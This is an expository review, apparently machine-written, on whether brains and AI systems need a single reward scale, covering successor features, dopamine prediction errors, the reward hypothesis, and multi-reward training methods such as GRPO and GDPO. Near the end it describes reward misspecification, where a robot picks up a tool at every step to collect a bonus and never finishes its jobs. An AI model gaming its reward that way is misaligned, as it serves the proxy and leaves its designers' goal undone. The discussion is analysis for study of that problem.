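Planning and stored predictions can also support each other. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) describes an artificial agent that plans more efficiently by using the successor representation to organise states and actions into a hierarchy.

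### Do people reuse old solutions?

Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021), in *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, tested whether people transfer learning between tasks in the way generalized policy improvement predicts. The main alternative was that people learn a general rule linking a task's description to the value of each action, so that similar tasks produce similar choices. Participants made two choices in a row to reach outcomes with several features, and the rewards for those features changed between tasks. Across three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one, people who learned the task tended to apply their old policies to new rewards.

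Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues followed this up in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks* (2025). They scanned 38 people playing a game about stolen gems. Each of four cities held fixed numbers of triangular, square and round gems (the features), while the market prices (the weights) changed from trial to trial. The table shows one arrangement.

| City | Triangles | Squares | Circles | Profit at practised prices (1, −1, 0) | Profit at new prices (1, −1, 1) |
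|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 120 | 50 | 110 | 70 | 180 |
| Tokyo | 60 | 200 | 20 | −140 | −120 |
| New York | 90 | 80 | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| London | 140 | 150 | 40 | −10 | 30 |

During practice, either Sydney or Tokyo was always the best choice. At the new prices, New York or London was always slightly better. Someone who used what they knew about the contents of every city should have switched to New York or London, while someone who considered only the cities that had worked before should have chosen the better of Sydney and Tokyo.

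People chose one of the two old favourites on 69% of the new trials, compared with 50% by chance. When they did, they picked the more profitable of the two 93% of the time, so they were not just repeating a habit. Their profit averaged 147 per trial. Always choosing the best city would have earned 180, and always choosing the better old favourite 165.

This is solid evidence that people reuse old solutions and pay attention to the new prices when they do, but weaker evidence for generalized policy improvement. Barreto and colleagues' rule considers every available action, so in a game with a single choice it would choose New York if the agent had stored what New York contains. The prediction that people will ignore New York also requires assuming that they remember only the successful cities. People had also visited each of the two unsuccessful cities only about three times per round of practice.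 Those who misjudged the contents of these cities more tended to reuse old solutions more (correlation 0.49), so some may have been planning with poor information.

When people saw new prices, a decoder applied to their brain scans identified the better old favourite 28.1% of the time from activity in visual areas and 25.9% of the time from activity in the dlPFC, compared with 25% for guessing. People with a stronger signal in the visual areas reused that favourite more often. The dlPFC signal disappeared when the researchers excluded the city people went on to choose, so it may have reflected the choice itself. The decoder found no sign of the gem numbers in any of the four regions tested, although people would need those numbers to calculate a profit from successor features. The experiment therefore supports the reuse of policies better than it supports the separate storage of features.

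### Where the single number returns

Separately stored predictions still have to be combined. When the hungry or thirsty animal applies its weights, it turns water and food into a single value of 3 or 4.5. The weights act as exchange rates, so an agent that chooses this way has a common currency in Sripada's sense, though it may calculate each total only when it needs one.

An agent that stores predictions separately from their worth can learn to predict water and food without an exchange rate between them. It needs one only when it has to trade water against food. An actor-critic learner, by contrast, needs a single scale of reward to learn but can choose without one. The agent's predictions still assume a particular policy, however, and it may have learned that policy from rewards on a single scale.

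An agent could also use the predictions without adding them up. Suppose a thirsty animal can take a path with successor features of 0.5 for water and 0.25 for food, or another with 0.4 for water and 0.9 for food. If it weights water by 8 and food by 2, the totals are 4.5 and 5, so it takes the second path. If it always puts thirst first, it compares only the water predictions and takes the first path. Evidence that the brain stores predictions separately from what they are worth is therefore compatible both with valuing options on one scale and with keeping their attributes separate.

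A weighted sum also can't represent every goal an agent might have. In the virtual zoo that Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues designed, people were paid according to the number of whichever animal they had fewer of. One plan might give four lions and four elephants for certain, while another gives an equal chance of two lions and six elephants or six lions and two elephants. Ignoring delays, both plans have successor features of 4 and 4, so they have the same value under any set of weights, even though the first earns 4 and the second earns only 2.

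Adding a feature for the smaller number of animals would solve this. Barreto and colleagues point out that suitable features can represent any reward exactly, because the reward itself can be a feature. But an agent whose only feature is its current reward has an ordinary value function and must relearn it when its wants change. Separate storage helps only if the agent has tracked the right features before they matter. An animal that has tracked only water and food has no prediction about shade when the weather turns hot.

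## Does dopamine carry one learning signal or several?

A brain that stores separate predictions about food and water needs a way to correct each one. Reinforcement learning algorithms use prediction errors to make these corrections, and the best-known candidates for carrying such errors in the brain are midbrain dopamine neurons. In the classical account, these neurons all broadcast the same reward prediction error. If so, the brain has to put food, water and every other reward on one scale before it can learn from them.

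### One error for every kind of reward

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace this account to a 1997 paper by Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague. In monkeys, 55% to 80% of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more when a reward, or a cue that predicted one, came unexpectedly. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and did not change their firing when a reward came exactly as predicted. This closely matches the error in a standard learning algorithm:

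δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward just received, V is the value function and γ is the discount factor. Every term is a single number.

If a monkey expects juice worth 3 and gets banana worth 3, the prediction error is zero, but the brain can compute this only if it values juice and banana in the same units. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* (Diederen and Fletcher, 2020) accordingly describes the value used to compute the error as a combination of a reward's type, amount, probability and delay.

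Other experiments support the idea that dopamine drives learning. A rat that already knows that a tone predicts food normally learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the food no longer causes a prediction error. When researchers activated dopamine neurons, rats did learn about such redundant cues. This is good evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal, but it doesn't show that the signal is a single number, because activating many neurons at once would also raise separate errors for food and water, if the brain has them.

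### Bids that change while the juice stays the same

Hill, Hickman and colleagues (2024) provide some of the best recent support for the classical account in *Dopamine neurons encode trial-by-trial subjective reward value in an auction-like task*. They trained two monkeys for several years to bid for juice in a Becker–DeGroot–Marschak auction, which encourages honest bids. On each trial, a picture showed which of three amounts of juice was on offer, and the monkey could bid up to 1.2 ml of water for it.

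The monkeys bid more for larger amounts of juice, but their bids for the same amount varied from trial to trial. Bids for all three amounts tended to rise and fall together, which suggests that the monkeys' desire for juice was changing and that they were not just bidding carelessly.

Of 268 probable dopamine neurons, 73 responded to the picture in proportion to the bid the monkey made seconds later. Their average response rose with the bid even when the amount of juice was constant. This relationship was significant in five of six tests (three amounts in each of two monkeys). When the monkeys made similar bids for different amounts, the responses did not detectably differ. The activity of about 20 of these neurons could account for roughly 60% of the variation in the bids.

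These neurons evidently tracked how much the monkey valued the juice at that moment, not its volume. But Hill and colleagues selected the 73 neurons for tracking the bids, so dopamine neurons in general track value less well than these results suggest. The experiment also used only juice and water, so it cannot show that fluids and food share one error signal. Neurons that carried an error signal for fluids alone could have produced the same results.

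*Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids* (2025) compares rewards that are less alike. In 21 dopamine neurons, average responses to a cue for sugar solution and a cue for an opioid drug did not differ significantly, although the rats could tell the cues apart. About as many neurons responded more strongly to the sugar cue as responded more strongly to the opioid cue. Either a single shared error signal or two specialised groups of neurons of similar size would explain these results.

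### A separate error for each reward

The model in *Reward Bases* gives each type of reward its own value function and its own error:

total reward = Σ mᵢrᵢ

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(current)

total value = Σ mᵢVᵢ

Here i stands for a type of reward, such as food or water, and mᵢ for how much the animal currently needs it. The weights could depend on how far the body is from its set points, as in homeostatic models of reward. The total changes as soon as the needs change, and equals the value a classical learner would store if they never do.

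An experiment with salt shows the advantage of learning about attributes separately. Rats learned that one lever signalled sugar solution and another signalled unpleasantly salty water. Researchers then injected them with drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever, before tasting salt in their new state. In the model, a lever that predicts 5 units of salt is worth −5 when the weight on salt is −1, and +5 as soon as the weight becomes +1. In a classical learning model, the lever's value would stay at −5 until the rat tasted the salt again.

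Dopamine itself can change as quickly. After rats had eaten their fill of one reward, the lever for that reward triggered a smaller dopamine release in the ventral striatum on the first trial. A planner that looks ahead or an agent with successor features could also adapt at once, so these results do not favor this model over those alternatives. Its advantage is needing only a small change to the classical algorithm. In a simulated room with 36 squares and three kinds of object, the model did about as well as the successor representation while storing 108 numbers instead of 1,296.

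The classical account predicts that dopamine neurons will respond equally to equally valuable rewards of different types, whereas this model predicts that some neurons will respond more to one type. The researchers tested this on existing recordings of 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, which had seen pictures that predicted three amounts of juice and two amounts of banana. All 19 neurons responded more as the value of the reward rose, but in seven of them, how much the response rose with value depended on whether the reward was juice or banana. The researchers then shuffled the reward labels 1,000 times, and no shuffle produced as many as seven such neurons.

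Two neurons fired substantially less after the picture that predicted the larger amount of banana, even though that was the monkey's second-favourite reward. Across the 19 neurons, responses to the largest amounts of juice and banana were almost uncorrelated, whereas a single shared error should have made them rise together. But most neurons responded to both foods, in different proportions, which counts against a simple version of the model in which each neuron serves one type of reward. In a simulation, a network of such mixed neurons with random connections still learned the correct separate values for juice and banana.

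The original study of these neurons presented them as evidence that dopamine encodes overall value. The neurons could encode overall value and still respond more strongly to one food than another. For example, if a neuron's response rises by 3 for each unit of juice value and by 1 for each unit of banana value, it rises by an average of 2 per unit of value, plus or minus 1 depending on the food. But 19 neurons from one animal are weak evidence for a general theory.

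A larger experiment found less specialisation. Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025), in *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, taught mice that one tone meant food and another meant water, then imaged single dopamine neurons. Both tones drew responses from 62% of 69 neurons in thirsty mice and 72% of 84 neurons in hungry mice. Neurons that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other, though the response to one explained only 25% to 30% of the variation in the response to the other. Responses to the food tone were stronger in hungry mice, and responses to the water tone were stronger in thirsty mice. Activating neurons that cause hunger strengthened responses to the food tone but not to the water tone.

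These results make it unlikely that food and water cues activate separate sets of dopamine neurons. The neurons could carry an error that has already been weighted by need in other regions, which is where Mamaligas and colleagues think the weighting happens. Different neurons could also carry different mixtures of food and water errors. The overlap may be limited to cues, because earlier research found that food and water delivered straight to the stomach activate largely separate groups of dopamine neurons.

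### Splitting the prediction but not the reward

Dopamine neurons could also differ because each receives only part of the brain's description of a situation. In a feature-specific model, each neuron computes an error from the features it receives, such as a sight or a sound:

δᵢ = r/n + γVᵢ(next) − Vᵢ(current)

Here Vᵢ is the part of the predicted value that comes from feature i, and n is the number of features. Suppose a tone contributes 4 to the prediction and a light contributes 2. If the reward is 10, each feature is assigned half of it, so the errors are 5 − 4 = 1 for the tone and 5 − 2 = 3 for the light. The errors add up to 4, the same as the classical error (10 − 6).

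The formula resembles the one for separate reward types, but every neuron receives a share of the same reward, r, so food and water must still be valued on one scale. The model predicts that neurons will respond differently to cues but similarly to the reward itself.

Recordings from mice in a virtual maze fit this pattern. The mice earned water by turning towards the side on which they had seen more towers. As they moved through the maze, some dopamine neurons responded to the mouse's position, some to its viewing angle and some to the towers on one side, but they all responded to the water in much the same way. The neurons that responded to towers did more than register them, because they responded more strongly when a tower appeared on the side that already had more, which made a reward more likely.

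*Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* (2024) reports a dopamine signal for visual features in the dorsomedial striatum. This signal is also consistent with the model, but it might come from another visual pathway.

### Surprise about what arrives

Dopamine neurons also respond when a reward changes but its value does not. In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave rats chocolate or vanilla milk, which the rats liked equally. When one flavour unexpectedly replaced the other, dopamine neurons fired more, and the effect faded as the rats got used to the new flavour. A classical reward prediction error, which tracks only value, should be zero here. A hidden preference for one flavour cannot easily explain the result, because firing should then rise when the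 preferred flavour replaces the other and fall when the change is reversed.

The predictions behind these identity errors seem to depend on the OFC. In rats with OFC damage, the neurons fired at a high rate both before and after the flavour changed, as if both flavours were always unexpected. Errors about the amount of milk became weaker but did not persist in this way. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that the OFC matters more for predicting which reward is coming than for predicting its value. This fits the earlier finding that rats can make familiar choices without the OFC.

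To learn from an identity error, the brain needs information about what was unexpected. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, recorded 30 dopamine neurons in rats that received grape or tropical punch drinks. Individual neurons fired more after either change of flavour, without distinguishing between them. However, only in the first trials after a change, a decoder could identify the new flavour from the pattern across all 30 neurons. In people, a decoder applied to midbrain scans distinguished unexpected sweet smells from unexpected savoury ones about 63% of the time, against 50% by guessing.

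The decoder combined neurons from seven rats, so no brain region received the pattern it used. The experiment also does not show that other regions use such patterns to learn. However, a model with a separate error for each flavour could explain the extra firing. When vanilla replaces chocolate, the vanilla error is positive and the chocolate error is negative. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so they can speed up more than they can slow down, and their total activity could rise even if the two errors are equally large.

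Errors that involve no reward at all are harder to explain. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025), rats heard pairs of neutral sounds, in which A always came before B and C before D. At first, all four sounds released similar amounts of dopamine in two parts of the striatum. The responses to B and D then declined faster than those to A and C. When the researchers reversed the order in a second group, the responses to B and D returned at once, so habituation to the sounds cannot fully explain the decline. Dopamine at the same recording sites later followed ordinary reward prediction errors.

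Costa and colleagues argue that models with separate errors for rewards or their features cannot easily explain this, because the sounds predicted nothing of value. A model with an error for each future event, like the errors that train a successor representation, could explain it. Stimulation experiments support this view. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports that activating dopamine neurons while rats learned which events go together helped them associate cues with the events that followed, but did not make the cues valuable.

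This is strong evidence against the claim that dopamine carries only a reward prediction error. It has little bearing on whether the brain uses a common currency, because the brain can learn that one sound follows another without valuing either.

### How one signal can also be several

The same dopamine neurons could supply a single error to one region and separate errors to others. Suppose one neuron's response is 3 × the juice error + the banana error, and a second neuron's is the juice error + 3 × the banana error. An animal gets juice worth 1 unit less than it expected and banana worth 2 units more. The first neuron's response is −3 + 2 = −1, and the second's is −1 + 6 = +5.

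A region that receives equal input from both neurons gets a total signal of +4. This total is always four times the overall error, which is +1 here. A region that receives input only from the first neuron gets −1. The first region would therefore learn as if the outcome had been better than expected, and the second as if it had been worse.

This may also explain why dopamine often looks like a single signal. Methods that measure the combined activity of many neurons, or the dopamine they release together, add up the separate errors, which hides the differences between them.

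The anatomy of dopamine neurons appears to allow separate messages, although their wide branching long seemed to rule this out. The branches of one neuron cover only about 2.7% of the striatum on its side of the brain, and dopamine probably reaches an effective concentration only within about a thousandth of a millimetre of where it is released. Simulations in *Feasibility of dopamine as a vector-valued feedback signal in the basal ganglia* (2023) showed that even broad, unspecific connections can deliver a usable error signal with several dimensions.

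Recent recordings confirm that regions receive different dopamine signals. *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals* (2026) reports that dopamine signals weight stimulus intensity and reward prediction error differently depending on the region that receives them. *Circuit-specific dopamine dynamics for distinct operations of decision computation* (2026) links dopamine in different parts of the monkey striatum to different steps of a decision. Neither result shows that one region learns about food and another about water, because each region could receive the same scalar reward error alongside other information.

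### Recordings that could decide

The most useful experiment would be to record many dopamine neurons in several animals while delivering unexpected food and water, in amounts that each animal's choices show it values equally. If the neurons carry one error, each should respond equally to both rewards. The feature-specific model also predicts similar responses, because in that model all neurons share the same reward. If the neurons carry separate errors for different reward types, some should consistently respond more to food and others more to water.

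Researchers would also need to follow the same neurons as the animal goes from hungry to thirsty. Mamaligas and colleagues could not do this because they could not reliably match neurons between days. In both states, a neuron that carries mostly food errors should respond more to food than other neurons do, even if hunger strengthens its response. Measuring dopamine release in several parts of the striatum at once would show whether any region receives mainly one type of error.

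Recordings alone cannot show what the receiving regions learn. If researchers can identify dopamine neurons that respond more to food than to water, they could activate only those neurons after a neutral sound, then test the animal's response to the sound when it is hungry and when it is thirsty. If dopamine carries a single prediction error, the sound should become attractive in both states, whereas separate errors for food and water should make it attractive mainly when the animal is hungry.

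## Can a single reward number express every goal given to an AI system?

An AI system that learns by reinforcement usually receives one reward number at each step, so its designers have to fit everything they want into that number. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces the belief that this is always possible to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. His reward hypothesis, from 2004, is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward.

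*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the different claim that intelligence arises because it helps an agent maximise reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go, received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end, yet it discovered new openings. Silver and colleagues, who include Sutton, expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. If they are right, a reward could make a system intelligent without expressing what its designers want.

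### The case for several rewards

The reward in *Reward is enough* is a scalar, which can represent a weighted combination of objectives. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that one reward may be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or learn to imitate. But they point out that most tasks outside board games involve conflicting objectives, and that some ways of ordering outcomes, such as strict priority, cannot be expressed as a scalar (Debreu's result).

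They also argue that an agent that observes only its total reward cannot readily adapt when priorities change, whereas an animal that predicts food and water separately can. Designers could give such an agent the current priorities as input and train it on many different sets of priorities, but it might then do badly with sets that were not in its training.

Vamplew and colleagues add that evolution selects only for reproduction but has produced animals with many separate drives. They doubt that a single reward could combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours or days. This argument is weaker than their point about adaptation, because a scalar reward can include a large penalty for each moment of pain and a small one for hunger. Keramati and Gutkin's formula already combines several bodily needs into one number.

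### When a weighted sum misses the best compromise

Scalarization is any rule that turns several rewards into one number, and the simplest rule is a weighted sum. Suppose a medical AI system can follow one of three treatment policies, which it scores for curing the illness and for avoiding side effects. The aggressive policy scores (10, 0), the gentle policy (0, 10) and the balanced policy (4, 4). If the cure has weight w and side effects have weight 1 − w, the scores are

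aggressive = 10w

gentle = 10(1 − w)

balanced = 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4.

Either the aggressive or the gentle policy scores at least 5 for any value of w, so no weighting selects the balanced one. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a fundamental disadvantage of linear scalarization, which cannot find solutions in concave regions, where the best available compromises lie below a straight line between more extreme options.

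However, the system could also toss a coin between the aggressive and gentle policies, which gives (5, 5) on average. That beats the balanced policy on both counts. Whether it is any good depends on what has to be balanced. Ding and colleagues distinguish two criteria, where f is the rule for combining the scores:

scalarised expected return = f(average scores)

expected scalarised return = average of f(scores in each case)

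If f takes the smaller of the two scores, the results are:

| Policy | Smaller of the average scores | Average of each patient's smaller score |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0 | 0 |
| Gentle | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss | 5 | 0 |

The failure to select the balanced policy matters only when each outcome has to be balanced. A commuter who wants a good balance of time and cost over a year may care only about averages, but a patient cares about their own treatment, and the coin toss leaves every patient either uncured or badly harmed.

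Even then, a scalar reward can express the goal, so the example shows a limit of weighted sums rather than of scalar rewards in general. At the end of treatment, the designers could set the reward to the lower of each patient's two scores, and the balanced policy would receive the most reward. The drawback is that the system has to keep track of both scores during treatment, because the reward is no longer a sum of separate rewards for cure and comfort.

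A different problem arises when only averages matter. With equal weights, the coin toss, the aggressive policy and the gentle policy all score 5, so a weighted sum gives the system no reason to toss the coin.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest experience, not on what came before. Most reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who must convey a task to a learning agent through such a reward. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. They proved that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

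One of their examples is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. An invented case shows why such tasks fail. A robot cleans a kitchen and then a bathroom, using a red or a blue cloth in each, and must not use the same cloth in both. If K and B are the rewards for using a given cloth in the kitchen and the bathroom, then

(K_red + B_blue) + (K_blue + B_red) = (K_red + B_red) + (K_blue + B_blue).

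The two acceptable plans on the left have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable plans on the right, so the acceptable plans cannot both score higher than both unacceptable ones, whatever the four rewards are.

Abel and colleagues also tested random sets of acceptable policies in small simulated environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no matching reward, so the problem is not limited to contrived cases. They also found efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists and report when none does. But the designer has to know the environment, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both.

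The robot's problem is easy to solve if its description of the current situation includes which cloth it used in the kitchen. The reward can then penalise using that cloth again and still be a single number. The theorem therefore limits rewards that ignore the past more than it limits single-number rewards.

### Five conditions for a scalar reward

Bowling and colleagues asked which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles over histories, and write A ≽ B when A is at least as good as B. A Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

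| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C |
| Independence | A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C |
| Continuity | If A ≽ B ≽ C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same step t before A and B multiplies the difference between them by γ(t) |

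Here p is a probability, and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. When the axioms hold, the utility u of a step t followed by a history h is

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where r is the reward and γ is the discount factor, which can now vary from step to step. The goal then favours whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. Bowling and colleagues have also published a computer-checked version of the proof.

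All the axioms except temporal γ-indifference come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Those four are enough for a scalar reward if it may depend on the whole history, because the reward for each step can be the change in utility that the step brings. The cleaning robot's task breaks only temporal γ-indifference, which does not allow an earlier step to reverse a preference. The robot should use the blue cloth in the bathroom if it used red in the kitchen, but the red cloth if it used blue. Rejecting this axiom means giving up rewards that ignore the past, and the agent then needs more memory.

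Skalse and Abate draw a harsher conclusion in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, because no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks that involve several objectives, risk aversion or requirements about what remains possible. They disagree with Bowling and colleagues less about the mathematics than about whether goals that break the axioms are reasonable. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express several kinds of task, assuming a fixed discount.

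### What it costs to reject an axiom

Anyone who thinks some values are incommensurable would naturally challenge the completeness axiom. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) ask how a designer could measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale. The axiom allows the designer to call them equally good but not to leave them unranked. If they are left unranked, the system may still have to choose between them, so its designers have to supply another rule, such as asking a person.

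Few people would deliberately give a system circular preferences, because for every option there would be another it preferred. But combining the preferences of a group can produce them by accident, as majority voting can. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, 2026) studies language models whose single reward is learned from many people's comparisons of pairs of answers. A reward model that can distinguish more features of the answers can represent people's judgments better, but it also exposes more conflicts that no single number can resolve. Dong proved that the model's avoidable error is exactly the sum of two parts, one that shrinks and one that grows as the model distinguishes more features.

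Limits on average risk break independence. Suppose a delivery drone should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its average risk of crashing to at most 3% a day. A fast route allows 10 deliveries at a 4% risk, and a slow route allows 4 at a 2% risk. Only the slow route meets the limit, so it is better. Now suppose bad weather grounds the drone on a random half of days. The fast route then averages 5 deliveries at a 2% risk, and the slow route averages 2 at a 1% risk. Both routes now meet the limit, so the fast route is better, even though the chance of being grounded is the same for both.

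The drawback of allowing such goals is that the best policy may have to be random. Without the weather, the drone does best by taking the fast route on a random 75% of days and staying at the depot on the rest, which gives 7.5 deliveries at a risk of exactly 3%. A reward of 1 per delivery minus 2.5 per percentage point of risk makes the fast route and staying at the depot equally good, so it doesn't favor the 75% mix over any other.

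In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that animals' drives work like these limits. They accept that having several drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula can combine them. They object that temperature or blood sugar has to stay within a survivable range, so each drive is a condition to meet rather than a quantity to maximise. But the conflict with independence arises when a limit applies to average risk. An animal that assigns death a large but finite negative value can satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

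Without continuity, one goal can take strict priority over another. Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that utility then becomes a list of numbers compared in order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on his theorem by adding a "safety first" axiom, under which any chance of a disaster makes a gamble worse than every safe option. With this axiom, utility needs only two numbers. The system first compares the probability of avoiding disaster and considers ordinary reward only to break ties. Unlike the drone, such a system never needs to act at random, and under mild conditions the same policy is best wherever it starts.

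Giving safety strict priority makes the system extremely cautious, because it has to give up any amount of ordinary reward for the slightest gain in safety. Outside simple examples, options rarely carry exactly equal risk, so ordinary reward might hardly ever affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that strict priority suits only objectives that people cannot trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon.

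### The goal, the training signal and the agent's own values

People debating scalar reward often confuse three questions that need separate answers: whether a goal must be expressible as one number, whether the signal that trains an agent must be one number, and whether the agent must value its options on one scale.

The axioms concern goals, and brain recordings provide little evidence about what a designer should want. People's inconsistent choices do not refute the reward hypothesis either, because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, stating a goal is different from behaving well in pursuit of it. Studies of people can still reveal which goals they hold. If people really refuse to trade a sacred value for anything, a designer who wants a system to respect that refusal may need something other than a scalar reward.

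A training signal can differ from the goal it is meant to convey. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the form of a sentence and preferences to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged. But adding a seemingly harmless bonus can change them. If a runner earns a bonus for each improvement on the previous day's time and loses nothing for getting slower, the best strategy is to alternate between slowing down and improving.

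*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment. Suppose a robot earns 100 for finishing a job, which it can do once every 100 steps, for an average of 1 per step. Picking up a tool is worth 50 as a means to finishing. If the designer mistakenly adds 4% of that value to the reward, the robot earns 2 each time it picks up the tool, so it does better by picking it up at every step than by finishing jobs. The error is in what the designer rewards, and splitting the reward into several numbers would not by itself correct it.

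Evidence about dopamine is relevant to how AI systems are trained. If dopamine neurons carry separate prediction errors for food and water, a brain can learn from several signals, but that would not show that an AI system has to. One signal is enough for much of what animals learn if the neurons carry only a single error, though it may not be enough for every goal. Hamidi and Deacon cite feature-specific dopamine errors as a challenge to scalar reward, but the feature-specific model still starts from a single reward.

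Brain evidence is most relevant to internal values, because it can show that a working decision-maker keeps attributes separate. But an agent trained on a single reward number can still represent attributes separately, as the network trained by Balasubramani and colleagues did, and an agent that receives several rewards may add them up immediately. An engineer therefore cannot infer how many numbers an AI system uses from finding separate attributes in monkey OFC. To find out, researchers would have to examine the system's internal activity and test which of the quantities they find there affect its choices.

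## What changes when AI systems are trained on several rewards?

For a language model, the single reward number often comes from another network, called a reward model. Annotators compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. From many such comparisons, the reward model learns to give each answer one score, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people prefer:

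P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, people should pick A about 73% of the time. The language model then answers new questions, and reinforcement learning makes its high-scoring answers more likely.

### What one score leaves out

Annotators weigh helpfulness, honesty and harm differently. Suppose answer A explains in detail how to treat a burn at home, while answer B gives less detail but advises the reader to see a doctor. If 60% of annotators care most about helpfulness and always pick A, and 40% care most about avoiding harm and always pick B, the reward model learns to score A 0.41 higher than B. It would learn the same gap if every annotator were almost indifferent and picked A 60% of the time. A deep disagreement and a near tie thus produce the same scores, and a system that maximises those scores will give everyone A.

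A single score also doesn't show what is wrong with an answer, because an unhelpful answer, a false one and a dangerous one can all score −1. Developers can avoid this by training a separate reward model for each criterion, or by having another model score each answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. But training can only make a given answer more or less likely, so developers still have to combine the separate scores at some point.

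### Adding first or normalising first

A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Developers who use several rewards usually add them up before this step. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding them up loses information.

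Suppose the model writes two answers to each of two questions, and each answer can earn one point on each of two criteria. For the first question, the better answer scores higher on one criterion and ties on the other. For the second, the better answer scores higher on both.

| | Total rewards | Add, then normalise | Normalise each criterion, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins on one criterion | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | −1 and +1 |
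| Wins on both criteria | 0 and 2 | −1 and +1 | −2 and +2 |

Dividing by the standard deviation, which is 0.5 for the first question and 1 for the second, removes the difference between the two totals. Liu and colleagues give 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2 because they use the sample standard deviation, which is larger for small groups, but the pattern is the same.

Their method, GDPO, normalises each criterion separately, adds the results, and then rescales all the advantages in a training batch together. In a batch of just these four answers, ±1 and ±2 would become about ±0.63 and ±1.26, so winning on both criteria would still count twice as much as winning on one.

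GDPO can still lose information when it adds the advantages for each criterion. Suppose two answers meet only the first criterion and a third meets only the second. All three total rewards are 1, so GRPO gives every answer an advantage of zero. GDPO gives the answers +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 for the first criterion and −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41 for the second, which cancel out when added with equal weights. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in this case, but that is true only before the addition.

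Normalising each criterion also changes how much the criteria count relative to each other. If 8 of 16 answers are short enough, each short answer scores 2 higher than a long one after normalisation. If only one of the 16 is correct, it scores 4.1 higher than the others. The same reward of 1 therefore counts about twice as much when one answer earns it as when half of them do. The scale adjusts to the range of answers, much as value signals in the OFC adjust to the range of offers.

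### Measured gains and costs

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods by training small models to use software tools, with one reward for correct tool calls and one for correct formatting. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 32.8% over five runs with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. Formatting was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a model twice the size, GDPO improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and formatting by 0.6.

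They also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). In some runs, an answer earned the reward for length only if it was also correct. The table shows how a model with 7 billion parameters did on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
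| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length counts only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length counts only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

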